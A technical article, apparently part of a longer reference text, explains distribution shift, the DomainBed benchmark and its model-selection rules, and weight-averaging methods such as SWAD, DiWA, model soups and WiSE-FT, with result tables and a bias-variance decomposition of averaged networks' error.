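# Weight averaging and gradient-invariance penalties under distribution shift, and why they do not predict error

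## Distribution shift, and the difference between lowering error and predicting it

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. Models usually make more errors under distribution shift, and researchers have proposed many training methods to reduce these errors. Weight averaging combines several trained networks into one by averaging their parameters. Gradient-based invariance penalties add a term to the training loss that grows when the gradients of the loss differ between groups of training data. Both methods can lower error on shifted data in some settings, but neither estimates how large a given model's error will be on new data, which is a separate problem with its own methods.

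Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, illustrate the problem with a classifier for photographs of cows and camels. In the training photographs, most cows stand in green pasture and most camels in desert. A network can reach a low training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, but it then fails on a picture of a cow on a beach. This example is a thought experiment, but networks trained on medical images have failed in the same way. Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2022), in *Fishr*, note that most networks built to detect Covid-19 from chest scans were useless in the clinic because they had exploited biases in the data, such as the patients' age or body position.

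### Domains, ordinary training and out-of-distribution error

A source domain is a data distribution used in training, and a target domain is the different distribution on which the model is tested. In the notation of Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, $p_S(X,Y)$ and $p_T(X,Y)$ are the joint distributions of inputs and labels in the two domains. The out-of-distribution (OOD) error of a network $f$ with weights $\theta$ is its expected loss on the target domain:

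$$\mathcal{E}_T(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_T}\left[\ell(f(x,\theta),y)\right]$$

If the loss $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this is the share of target examples that the network misclassifies, or one minus its accuracy.

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is ordinary training. It adjusts the weights to minimise the average loss over all the training examples, whichever domain they came from. It is the baseline for every method discussed below. ERM will use any feature that helps on the training data, including spurious features, which predict the label in training but may not do so on the target domain.

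Data from several source domains can help to expose such features. Suppose that 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand in pasture and 90% in another's. The link between cows and green backgrounds is strong in both countries, but it varies, and Arjovsky and colleagues take the variation as a sign that a model should ignore the background. Pooling the photographs hides the variation. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes the general setting, called domain generalisation, in which the training algorithm gets labelled data from several source domains and no data from the target. In unsupervised domain adaptation, the algorithm also gets unlabelled inputs from the target.

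### Diversity shift and correlation shift

*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) separates two kinds of shift. It assumes that some features of an input determine its label (the shape of the animal) and the others do not (the background, the drawing style). It also assumes that the label-determining features keep the same relation to the label everywhere, so any problem caused by the shift must come from the other features. Let $z$ be a value of those other features, and let $p$ and $q$ be the probability densities in training and test.

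Some values of $z$ occur in only one of the two domains. Pencil lines are an example, when every training image is a photograph and every test image a sketch. Ye and colleagues collect these values in a set $\mathcal{S}$ and define diversity shift as

$$D_{\mathrm{div}}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz$$

On $\mathcal{S}$ one of the two densities is always zero, so the integral adds up the probability that each domain puts on features the other lacks. A sketch of a horse looks different from the other domain's images of horses, but its correct label is still "horse".

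Other values of $z$ occur in both domains but go with different labels. They form the set $\mathcal{T}$, and correlation shift is

$$D_{\mathrm{cor}}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y}|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz$$

The sum measures how much the label probabilities change for a given feature value, and the square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either domain. Both quantities lie between 0 and 1. If cows moved to the desert and camels to the pasture, all the backgrounds would be familiar and this would be a correlation shift.

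Ramé and Kirchmeyer's group defines diversity shift more briefly, as a change in the distribution of inputs, $p(X)$, and correlation shift as a change in the distribution of labels given inputs, $p(Y\mid X)$. Other authors call these covariate shift and concept shift.

To measure the two quantities on real data, Ye and colleagues train a network to predict which domain an image and its label came from. They then estimate the densities of the network's learned features and apply the formulas. Most datasets show mainly one kind of shift. Diversity shift dominates in PACS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita, three image collections described below, and in Camelyon17, a set of tumour images from different hospitals. Correlation shift dominates in Colored MNIST, NICO and a modified version of CelebA. They also find a non-trivial correlation shift between ImageNet, the standard image-classification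 dataset, and ImageNet-V2, a later version that looks almost the same to people.

Ye and colleagues warn that the magnitude of a shift does not indicate how hard generalisation will be in absolute terms. They offer it as a guide to which algorithms are likely to do better than others. Measuring the shift also requires labels from the target domain, and anyone who has those can measure the error directly.

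Deployed models may also meet both kinds of shift at once. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) evaluated over 100,000 models, covering 26 algorithms and 168 pairs of source and target data, including pairs that combined unseen feature values with spurious correlations. Combined shifts usually hurt accuracy more than single ones, although the effect of a hard shift tended to outweigh that of an easier one. An algorithm that helped against one shift also tended to help against others. This is in tension with OoD-Bench, where no algorithm consistently beat ERM on both kinds. The disagreement remains unresolved because the two studies share only a few algorithms, and Ye and colleagues say that noise makes it unclear whether any pattern in OoD-Bench holds across datasets with the same dominant shift.

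### Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST is a clear, artificial example of correlation shift. Arjovsky and colleagues built it from MNIST, a collection of greyscale handwritten digits, to test whether a training method can make a network ignore a spurious feature. The task is to classify each digit as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9).

1. Give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for 5 to 9.
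2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, which the network has to predict.
3. Copy the final label into a colour code, and flip the code with probability 0.1 in one training domain, 0.2 in the other and 0.9 in the test domain.
4. Colour the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

Colour agrees with the label for 90% and 80% of the images in the two training domains, and for 10% in the test domain. A model that uses only colour therefore has 10% accuracy on the test domain. An ideal model that uses only shape has 75% accuracy in every domain, because a quarter of the labels contradict the shape. On the training data, colour gives an average accuracy of 85%, compared with 75% for shape, so minimising training error alone favours colour.

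ERM networks do rely on colour. Over ten runs, the ones that Ramé and colleagues trained for the Fishr paper averaged 86.4% accuracy on the training domains and 14.0% on the test domain. The same networks scored 71.0% on test digits with the colour removed, so they had learned the shapes nearly as well as the label noise allows but relied on colour when it was present.

We can also use this example to check the formula for correlation shift. If the 90% domain is the only source, each colour covers about half the images in both domains, and the probability that a red digit has label 1 falls from 0.9 to 0.1, so $D_{\mathrm{cor}}$ is 0.8. Ye and colleagues estimated from data a correlation shift of 0.67 and a diversity shift of 0.00 for this case. When they kept the original colour correlation and turned the test digits blue instead, they estimated a correlation shift of 0.00 and a diversity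 shift of 0.93.

### The DomainBed protocol

By 2020 the literature on domain generalisation held dozens of algorithms, which their inventors had tested on different datasets, with different networks and different ways of tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare them under equal conditions. It contains Colored MNIST, a set of rotated digits and five collections of real images:

| Dataset | Domains | Images | Classes |
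|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | art, cartoons, photos, sketches | 9,991 | 7 |
| VLCS | four photographic datasets | 10,729 | 5 |
| Office-Home | art, clip art, product images, real photographs | 15,588 | 65 |
| Terra Incognita | camera traps at four locations | 24,788 | 10 |
| DomainNet | clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, real photographs, sketches | 586,575 | 345 |

The protocol holds out one domain as the target, trains on all the others, and repeats this until every domain has been the target once. For each algorithm and target, it draws 20 random configurations of hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as learning rate or penalty strength. It uses 80% of each domain for training or final evaluation and the other 20% for choosing among the 20 configurations. It runs the whole procedure three times with new random choices to produce error bars. For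 real images, the network is a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, already trained on ImageNet.

Someone still has to pick one of the 20 models, and the choice of rule can matter more than the choice of algorithm. Training-domain selection pools the held-back 20% of all the source domains and takes the model with the highest accuracy there. Test-domain selection, which many papers call oracle selection, takes the model with the highest accuracy on labelled data from the target domain. (DomainBed also includes a cross-validation rule that holds out each source domain in turn.)

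A person about to deploy a model cannot use test-domain selection, because the target data may not exist yet and usually have no labels if they do. With enough labels to compare 20 models, the deployer could measure each model's error directly or, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out, train on the labelled examples. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not regard the rule as valid benchmarking, but they report its results as a way to examine algorithms that do not yet have a proper selection rule. They allow only one query per configuration and no early stopping. A tight cap matters because, according to *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2023), the rule favours algorithms with more hyperparameters and training tricks, which have more freedom to tune on the test data.

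On Colored MNIST, results can depend heavily on how models are selected. With the reversed-colour domain as the target, ERM's accuracy was 10.0% under training-domain selection and 30.0% under test-domain selection. For invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the penalty method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed alongside the dataset, the figures were 10.1% and 65.2%. Some of the 20 IRM models had largely stopped using colour, but training-domain selection rejected them because they did worse on the source data. This effect is hard to see in published averages. DomainBed's overall score of 52.0% for ERM on Colored MNIST is the mean of 72.7%, 73.2% and 10.0%. In the runs behind the two high scores, the training data included the reversed domain, so colour carried almost no information about the label in the pooled data.

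On the real datasets, the gap is smaller and varies by dataset. For ERM, test-domain selection raised accuracy from 47.2% to 52.7% on Terra Incognita and from 85.7% to 87.1% on PACS, but made no clear difference on Office-Home. These gains are as large as many of the improvements reported for new methods, so results obtained under different selection rules are not directly comparable. For example, the main DomainBed results for Fishr use test-domain selection, and the training-domain results are in an appendix.

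The first DomainBed study compared ERM with eight other algorithms, and none of them beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one point under any of the selection rules.

### Lowering, ranking and estimating error

This literature often conflates three tasks. Lowering OOD error means finding a training procedure whose models make fewer mistakes on target domains than ERM's do. Ranking means ordering several trained models by OOD error without target labels, as in hyperparameter selection. Error prediction means estimating one fixed model's accuracy on a particular target domain, also without target labels.

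A method that lowers error does not necessarily succeed at the other two. Under test-domain selection, Fishr beat ERM by 0.2 points on PACS, 0.6 on Terra Incognita and 0.5 on DomainNet. Its error rates on these datasets were about 13%, 46% and 58%. A reader who knew only that Fishr tends to do slightly better than ERM could not have predicted these rates, and benchmark researchers know the gains only because they have the target labels.

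Even ranking models by target accuracy is hard. On Colored MNIST, accuracy on held-out source data, the obvious score, ranks the colour-only model above the shape-only model, but the order reverses on the target domain. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that, within training runs, checkpoints with high validation accuracy also did badly on the test domain, and attributes this to spurious correlations in the validation data. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) keeps training-domain selection to avoid leaking test information, but says that it may not be the best guide and that better selection is an open research problem.

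Predicting error requires more than ranking models. Accurate error estimates would also rank the models, as long as the mistakes in the estimates were smaller than the gaps between models, but a ranking could be perfect whether the models were all around 90% accurate or all around 20%. Error also depends as much on the target domain as on the model. On Colored MNIST, the same trained ERM networks had an error of 86% on reversed colours and 29% on grey digits. Methods that try to predict error therefore generally start from unlabelled examples of the target domain.

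## How weights are averaged, from one training run to many

Averaging the weights of several trained networks can produce a useless network, even if the originals are good and share an architecture, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights.

A network with two hidden units is enough to show this. Let $\mathrm{relu}(z)=\max(0,z)$, a function that hidden units in many image networks apply to their input, and let

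$$f(x) = v_1\,\mathrm{relu}(w_1x) + v_2\,\mathrm{relu}(w_2x)$$

With $w=(1,-1)$ and $v=(1,-1)$, the network computes $\mathrm{relu}(x)-\mathrm{relu}(-x)$, which equals $x$ for every input. Swapping the two hidden units gives $w=(-1,1)$ and $v=(-1,1)$. This only changes the order of two terms in a sum, so the swapped network also computes $x$. But averaging the two sets of weights gives zero in every position, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input. Ensembling, which averages the predictions, would still give $x$.

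At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the straight line between the two sets of weights, the network computes $(1-2\alpha)^2x$. The output shrinks gradually, to $x/4$ a quarter of the way along and to zero at the midpoint, and then recovers.

Larger networks have many more such swaps. A hidden layer of 64 units has about $10^{89}$ possible orderings, and all of them give the same function if the next layer's weights are reordered to match. Nothing makes two networks that start from different random weights end up with the same ordering.

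### Linear mode connectivity

*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) gives a way to measure this problem. Let $\mathcal{E}(W)$ be the error of a network with weights $W$. The error barrier between two networks is the highest error on the straight line between them, minus the mean of their own errors:

$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\mathcal{E}\big((1-\alpha)W_1+\alpha W_2\big)-\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{E}(W_1)+\mathcal{E}(W_2)\big)$$

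Two networks are linearly mode connected if this barrier is about zero. In the two-unit example, with squared error as the loss and inputs whose mean square is 1, the barrier is 1. The paper tests a starting point by training two copies of the network from it with different data orders and augmentations (random changes to the training images, such as crops and flips), then measuring the barrier between the results.

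Fine-tuning, which continues the training of an already trained network on new data, usually passes this test if both runs start from the same pretrained network. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, compared image classifiers fine-tuned from one ImageNet network with classifiers trained from random weights. The new data were chest X-rays and three DomainNet domains. They found no barrier between two fine-tuned networks and a clear barrier between two networks trained from random weights, even when both runs began with the same random weights. A shared starting point is therefore not enough unless training from it keeps both runs in the same region.

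The fine-tuned networks also stayed closer together in weight space. On the clip-art domain, two of them were 178 apart, compared with 822 for two networks trained from random weights. The difference was smaller on the X-rays, 200 against 255. A plausible explanation, in terms of the two-unit example, is that pretraining has already determined which hidden unit computes what, and fine-tuning changes the weights too little to reorder the units.

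Neyshabur and colleagues say such networks lie in the same basin, a region of weight space where the loss is low and nearly constant. They define a basin as convex, so it contains the averages of its points. This matters when averaging more than two networks, because low barriers between pairs do not guarantee low error at the mean of the group.

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that language classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained model could fall into a small set of separate basins. Reordered hidden units were probably not the cause, because when the researchers tried to match neurons across runs, the best match they found was the original order. Networks in the same basin tended to generalise in similar ways under distribution shift, so the barriers between basins separated models that had learned different solutions.

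### Averaging within one training run

If the members lie in one basin, the mean of $M$ sets of weights,

$$\theta_{\mathrm{WA}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\theta_m,$$

gives a usable network. Ramé and colleagues show that it also behaves much like an ensemble of the members. Each member's weights are the mean plus some deviation, and a small deviation changes the prediction roughly in proportion to its size. The deviations add up to zero, so these changes cancel when the ensemble averages its predictions. What remains is a difference that shrinks with the square of the distance between the members and their mean. The saving in computation is large, because an ensemble of 20 networks has to process each input 20 times and the averaged network only once.

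Weight averaging is older than deep learning. Around 1990, Polyak and Ruppert proposed averaging the successive weights of an optimisation run. According to *Weight Averaging* (2022), a speech recognition paper, researchers showed in 1996 that variance falls when you average networks that started from the same pretrained network and were trained on different data.

The easiest weights to obtain for averaging are checkpoints, which are saved at different points of a single training run. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which Izmailov and colleagues introduced in 2018, made checkpoint averaging popular again. In its original form, SWA starts from a pretrained model and trains it with a learning rate that is either constant or rises and falls in cycles. The learning rate sets the size of each update, so keeping it high keeps the weights moving instead of letting them settle. SWA collects several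 checkpoints during training and averages them at the end. Izmailov and colleagues attributed the improvement to flatness, an explanation that the next section examines.

SWAD (stochastic weight averaging densely) adapts SWA to domain generalisation. Cha and colleagues, who proposed it in 2021, were concerned that a network fine-tuned on a few source domains soon overfits them. SWAD therefore searches for the iterations at which averaging should start and stop. The search adds three hyperparameters. Two set how long to wait before deciding that the validation loss has bottomed out or begun to rise, and the third sets how much of a rise to tolerate. Cha and colleagues tuned them separately for each dataset.

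Arpit and colleagues replaced this search with a simple moving average, which they proposed partly to improve model selection. It gives equal weight to every checkpoint from batch 100 until the end of training. A program can update the mean after each step, so it has to store only one extra copy of the network:

$$\bar\theta_{n} = \frac{n-1}{n}\,\bar\theta_{n-1} + \frac{1}{n}\,\theta_n$$

Here $\theta_n$ is the $n$th set of weights included in the average. The moving average is simpler than SWAD and nearly as accurate. Its published mean accuracy on DomainBed's five real-image datasets was 66.5%, compared with 66.9% for SWAD.

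### Interpolating with the pretrained model, and model soups

Fine-tuning can reduce accuracy on shifted data while raising it on the data used for tuning. CLIP models, which are trained on pairs of images and captions, are one example. A CLIP model used without fine-tuning is called a zero-shot model, and it classifies an image by comparing it with a text description of every class. Buades and Lisani (2026), in *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging*, evaluated a CLIP model before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet. Its ImageNet accuracy rose from 63.3% to about 78%. Its average accuracy on three shifted versions of ImageNet, which contain difficult photographs, artistic renditions and sketches, fell from 47.2% to between 41% and 42%.

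WiSE-FT, which Wortsman and colleagues published in 2022, tries to keep both advantages by moving part of the way back towards the zero-shot model:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{zero-shot}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

The average combines only two models, and the experimenter sets their proportions by choosing $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the zero-shot model, and $\alpha=1$ gives the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning started from the zero-shot weights, so the two models are often close enough that networks with weights between theirs work well.

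Model soups, which another group led by Wortsman introduced in the same year, average the weights of many fine-tuned models. Practitioners commonly fine-tune a model with dozens of hyperparameter settings, keep the model with the best validation accuracy, and discard the rest. A uniform soup averages all of them. A greedy soup considers them in decreasing order of validation accuracy and adds each one only if the average does not get worse on the validation data. This excludes models that would lower validation accuracy, but the validation data normally come from the training distribution, so the check does not test how the soup performs on target domains.

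### Diverse weight averaging

Checkpoints from a single run share their hyperparameters, data order and augmentations, and tend to make the same mistakes, so there is less to gain from averaging them than from averaging models that err on different inputs. Diverse weight averaging (DiWA) instead averages models from separate runs, keeping the runs similar enough that their weights can still be averaged.

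The procedure, as Ramé and colleagues applied it to DomainBed, has five steps:

1. Take a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and add a new final layer, the classifier, for the classes of the task. Every run starts from these same weights, including the classifier's.
2. Draw 20 hyperparameter configurations from mild ranges.
3. Fine-tune the network once with each configuration, using ERM on the pooled source domains. From each run, keep the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on held-out source data.
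4. Choose the members. Uniform selection takes all the runs. Greedy selection, which the paper calls restricted, ranks them by held-out source accuracy and goes down the list, adding a network if the average is at least as accurate on the held-out source data with it as without it.
5. Average the members' weights and use the result as one network.

All the runs start from the same classifier, which can be random or come from linear probing, where the classifier is trained alone while the rest of the network stays frozen. With linear probing, the models end up closer together because they don't have to learn a classifier from nothing.

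Mild hyperparameter ranges are the other condition. Ramé and colleagues borrowed theirs from SWAD, and they are much narrower than DomainBed's own:

| Hyperparameter | DomainBed's range | DiWA's mild range |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-3.5}$ | $1$, $3$ or $5\times10^{-5}$ |
| Batch size | 8 to about 45 | 32 |
| Dropout | 0, 0.1 or 0.5 | 0, 0.1 or 0.5 |
| Weight decay | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-4}$ |

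DomainBed already requires 20 runs to tune ERM, so DiWA with 20 members needs no extra training. It also uses the 19 networks that ordinary model selection would discard. The largest version averages 60 networks, 20 from each of three random splits of the data into training and validation parts. The 60 networks have no validation set in common, so this version can only use uniform selection.

DiWA is mechanically close to a model soup, as Ramé and colleagues acknowledge, and differs mainly in purpose. Wortsman and colleagues wanted a better use for the models left over from a hyperparameter search, and tested soups on variants of ImageNet. Ramé and colleagues were looking for diverse models to average, and tested DiWA on transfer between domains.

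To test whether separate runs are worth the extra training, they collected 60 checkpoints from one good run on Office-Home and 60 from different runs. They ranked each group by validation accuracy and averaged the weights of the top $M$, for $M$ from 1 to 60. Both averages started at the same target accuracy and improved as $M$ grew, but the average from separate runs improved more.

### DiWA's results on DomainBed

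Ramé and colleagues used training-domain selection throughout. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The top three rows come from earlier papers, and the rest come from DiWA's own runs with linear probing. CORAL, the strongest invariance method in the comparison, penalises differences between domains in the statistics of a network's features.

| Method | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average |
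|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, published | 85.5 | 77.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 63.3 |
| CORAL, published | 86.2 | 78.8 | 68.7 | 47.6 | 41.5 | 64.6 |
| SWAD, published | 88.1 | 79.1 | 70.6 | 50.0 | 46.5 | 66.9 |
| ERM | 85.9 | 78.1 | 69.4 | 50.4 | 44.3 | 65.6 |
| Moving average, one run | 87.8 | 78.5 | 71.5 | 51.4 | 46.6 | 67.1 |
| Ensemble of 20 | 88.1 | 78.5 | 71.7 | 50.8 | 47.0 | 67.2 |
| DiWA, greedy, up to 20 | 88.0 | 78.5 | 71.5 | 51.6 | 47.7 | 67.5 |
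| DiWA, uniform, 20 | 88.7 | 78.4 | 72.1 | 51.4 | 47.4 | 67.6 |
| DiWA, uniform, 60 | 89.0 | 78.6 | 72.8 | 51.9 | 47.7 | 68.0 |

DiWA with 60 runs beats the published ERM average by 4.7 points, but about half of that gain comes from better ordinary training. ERM in DiWA's own best setup scores 65.6%, so averaging adds 2.4 points and the training changes account for the other 2.3. With the milder hyperparameters and a randomly initialized classifier, ERM already reaches 64.6%, the same as CORAL's published score, and linear probing adds another point. Training on DomainNet also ran for 15,000 steps, compared with 5,000 on the other datasets.

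A moving average of the weights from a single run provides most of the gain over ERM. It scores 67.1%, 1.5 points above ERM, and averaging 60 runs adds another 0.9 points. DiWA with only five runs also scores 67.1%. These differences are small enough for error bars to matter, but Ramé and colleagues could not compute any for the 60-run average because it would have taken too much compute. The 2,640 runs behind their main results took up most of about 20,000 GPU-hours.

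The gain is also uneven. The 60-run average is more than three points better than ERM on PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet, but only half a point better on VLCS. On one of VLCS's four target domains, averaging lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 62.4%. At one Terra Incognita camera site, accuracy fell from 59.9% to 57.2%, although ERM's result there varied by several points between repetitions.

Greedy selection is useful when some runs go badly. With random classifiers on Terra Incognita, the uniform average of 20 networks scored 48.9%, barely better than ERM's 48.3%, and greedy selection raised the score to 50.5%. With linear probing, the two selection rules performed nearly equally on that dataset, and uniform selection was slightly better overall.

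The average can include networks trained with methods other than ERM. With the "Art" domain of Office-Home as the target, a single ERM network had an accuracy of 62.9%, and averaging the weights of 60 ERM networks raised it to 67.7%. Ramé and colleagues reached 69.1% by averaging 60 networks trained with ERM, CORAL or Interdomain Mixup, which trains on blends of images from different domains. Averaging can therefore be combined with invariance penalties, at least for CORAL, and networks trained with different objectives can still share a basin.

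### What breaks the average

The same target domain shows what happens when the two conditions on DiWA's runs fail. Ramé and colleagues relaxed one condition at a time and compared the average of 20 networks with an ensemble of the same 20:

| Starting classifier | Hyperparameter ranges | Averaged weights | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Mild | 67.3% | 66.1% |
| Different in each run | Mild | 65.0% | 67.5% |
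| Shared | Extreme (DomainBed's) | 56.6% | 64.3% |

Extreme hyperparameters reduce accuracy the most. The averaged network falls to 56.6%, more than six points below a single ERM network trained with mild settings. The ensemble loses less than two points, because some configurations produce poor networks. Most of the averaged network's drop must therefore come from combining incompatible weights. Different learning rates alone can cause this. In pairs of networks, predictions differed more as the gap between learning rates grew, but when the gap was large enough, the averaged network stopped behaving like an ensemble.

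Different starting classifiers have a milder effect. They lower the weight average's accuracy by 2.3 points and raise the ensemble's by 1.4, since the extra diversity helps when only predictions are combined. An ensemble of 60 networks reaches 68.5%. Averaging the weights of 60 networks that share a random starting classifier gives 67.7%, which linear probing raises to 69.2%.

In the main comparison, the ensemble that scored 67.2% on DomainBed had members that all started from the same classifier, which helps weight averaging but limits an ensemble. The Office-Home results suggest that an ensemble whose members started from different classifiers might have come closer to DiWA. The firmer advantage of weight averaging is that the compute needed for prediction does not grow with the number of members.

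### Averaging since 2025

DiWA's benchmark results date from 2022 and use a ResNet-50. Researchers have since tested how much averaging adds to well-tuned training and looked for better ways to combine the weights.

Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping (2025), in *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?*, studied averaging within a single run on AlgoPerf, a benchmark for training algorithms. The benchmark's designers set a target score for each task by heavily tuning four optimisers. The study used seven tasks, including image classification, medical image reconstruction, speech recognition and translation, and started from NadamW, an optimiser that already does well on the benchmark.

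It tested two kinds of average. Latest weight averaging (LAWA), from *Stop Wasting My Time!* (2022), takes the mean of the last $k$ checkpoints, so older weights drop out. The original version saved a checkpoint after each pass through the data and used $k=6$. Results were worse when $k$ was above 16. An exponential moving average (EMA) keeps all past weights but gives older ones less influence. Each update replaces the stored average $\bar\theta$ with $\gamma\bar\theta+(1-\gamma)\theta$, where $\theta$ is the current weights and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1.

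LAWA and EMA both reached the target scores in 82% of the steps that NadamW needed. One run through the whole set of tasks took 612 GPU-hours with NadamW alone, 550 with LAWA (10% less) and 541 with EMA (12% less). The best window for LAWA covered about 1% of the training steps, while the moving average of Arpit and colleagues covers 98% of a 5,000-step DomainBed run.

When training ran for its full length, averaging improved the final model very little. Image-classification accuracy rose from 79.05% to 79.11% with LAWA and 79.23% with EMA, and the translation score rose from 31.16 to about 31.4. When a badly chosen learning rate kept NadamW from reaching a target, it still missed the target with averaging.

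Ajroldi and colleagues trace this to learning-rate decay, the usual practice of shrinking the updates towards zero as training ends. Decay and averaging both remove the noise that large updates leave in the weights. Averaged checkpoints from a long run performed about as well as a shorter run whose learning rate had already decayed. Averaging improved the final model substantially when there was no decay or only partial decay, but helped little after full decay. On most tasks averaging could not replace decay altogether, and the best results came from using both.

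These scores are for held-out data from the training distribution, so they do not contradict the gains on DomainBed, but they do suggest a partial explanation for those gains. Ramé and colleagues list no learning-rate decay among the hyperparameters for their DomainBed runs, so a well-chosen decay schedule might have given ERM some of the 1.5 points it gained from the moving average. Testing this would require DomainBed runs with and without decay.

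Researchers have also studied whether the members could be trained together, with their combination in mind. In *A Distributional Optimisation Perspective on Combining Models in Deep Learning*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat the set of models as a probability distribution over weights and optimise that distribution. They compare ensembles with averages of low-rank adapters, which are small trainable additions to the weight matrices of a large frozen model. An ensemble's combined prediction is linear in the distribution, so a convex loss makes the training objective convex, and existing convergence proofs apply. These proofs do not carry over to averaged adapters, whose objective is not convex in general because the network is non-linear in its weights.

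In the two-unit network from the start of this section, the ensemble of two perfect models is also perfect, but their weight average outputs zero. This could not happen if the loss were convex in the weights, because averaging two perfect models would then never raise the loss. Weight averaging therefore still depends on finding models in the same basin, which experimenters have to check case by case.

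If some combinations are better than others, an experimenter can also search for a good one. Buades and Lisani's method, barycentric anchored search, needs a pretrained model $\omega_P$, two fine-tuned versions $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$, and a set of labelled validation images:

1. Average the two fine-tuned models to get a third candidate, $\omega_3$.
2. Move each of the three candidates along the line through the pretrained model, to $\omega_i+\lambda(\omega_P-\omega_i)$. Try eight values of $\lambda$ between $-0.8$ and $0.8$, where positive values move towards the pretrained model and negative values away from it. Replace a candidate whenever a move improves its validation accuracy.
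3. Average the three updated candidates to get a fourth, and repeat the search on all four with eight much smaller steps, between $-0.04$ and $0.04$.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest validation accuracy.

The search tries 56 moves and trains nothing. Buades and Lisani applied it to CLIP ViT-B/32, one of the smaller CLIP models, with two versions fine-tuned on ImageNet. They ran it four times, guided either by ImageNet images or by a random fifth of one of the three shifted datasets, and tested on images that the search had not used. They also compared it with Model Stock, a method by Jang and colleagues that combines the same three models layer by layer, in proportions that it calculates from their positions in weight space without any validation data. All figures are accuracies in per cent:

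| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A (difficult photographs) | ImageNet-R (renditions) | ImageNet-Sketch | Mean of the three shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 63.3 | 31.8 | 67.7 | 42.2 | 47.2 |
| Better fine-tuned model | 78.4 | 25.0 | 59.2 | 41.4 | 41.9 |
| Average of the two fine-tuned models | 79.0 | 26.0 | 61.3 | 43.5 | 43.6 |
| Model Stock | 79.7 | 32.4 | 67.1 | 47.1 | 48.9 |
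| Search guided by ImageNet | 79.5 | 30.6 | 65.5 | 46.4 | 47.5 |
| Search guided by ImageNet-A | 76.4 | 35.7 | 71.5 | 48.3 | 51.8 |
| Search guided by ImageNet-R | 71.3 | 35.8 | 71.5 | 46.8 | 51.4 |
| Search guided by ImageNet-Sketch | 77.2 | 35.7 | 71.3 | 48.7 | 51.9 |

Simply averaging the two fine-tuned models recovers little of the accuracy that fine-tuning lost on shifted data. Combinations that include the pretrained model do much better. The search beats Model Stock only when it uses labelled images from a shifted dataset. With only ImageNet images, it does worse than Model Stock on all four test sets.

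When the guiding images come from the same dataset as the test images, the search is close to test-domain selection and has the same drawback that a deployer seldom has such labels. On shifted datasets not used in the search, the chosen combination beats Model Stock in five of six results. For example, the model chosen with sketches scores 71.3% on renditions, compared with 67.1% for Model Stock. Labels from one kind of shift can therefore help choose a combination that does better on another, although its ImageNet accuracy is 2.5 to 8.4 points lower than Model Stock's.

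It is less clear how much the search itself contributes. For values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, moving a fine-tuned model towards the pretrained one is exactly WiSE-FT. Buades and Lisani do not compare their method with WiSE-FT when its mixing proportion is tuned on the same validation images, so the extra candidates might add little to that simpler method. All three shifted datasets are variants of ImageNet, and Buades and Lisani leave larger architectures and other kinds of pretraining to future work.

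## Why averaging helps under some shifts and not others

Averaging several networks cancels the mistakes that differ between networks and keeps the ones they share. How much it helps on a target domain therefore depends on which kind of mistake the shift causes. Ramé and colleagues derived a formula that separates the two kinds in the expected error of a weight average, and used it to argue that averaging works against diversity shift but not correlation shift.

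### The four terms of the error

The formula treats the outcome of training as random. A run depends on the sample of source data and on choices such as the hyperparameters, the data order and the number of steps, and each draw of these gives a different network. Let $\bar f(x)$ be the mean prediction for input $x$ over all the networks that could result. With squared error as the loss, the expected target error of a single network is the average over the target domain of

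$$\mathrm{bias}^2(x,y)+\mathrm{var}(x)$$

Bias is $y-\bar f(x)$, the error that would remain after averaging the predictions of infinitely many networks. Variance is the mean squared difference between one network's prediction and $\bar f(x)$.

For a network whose weights are the average of $M$ members, the expected target error is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_T}\left[\mathrm{bias}^2(x,y)+\frac{\mathrm{var}(x)}{M}+\frac{(M-1)\,\mathrm{cov}(x)}{M}\right]+O(\bar\Delta^2)$$

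Covariance is the mean product of two members' deviations from $\bar f(x)$. It is high when members tend to deviate in the same direction on the same inputs. If all members made identical predictions, covariance would equal variance and averaging would not reduce error. If their deviations were unrelated, covariance would be zero and averaging would reduce the variance to $1/M$ of its original value.

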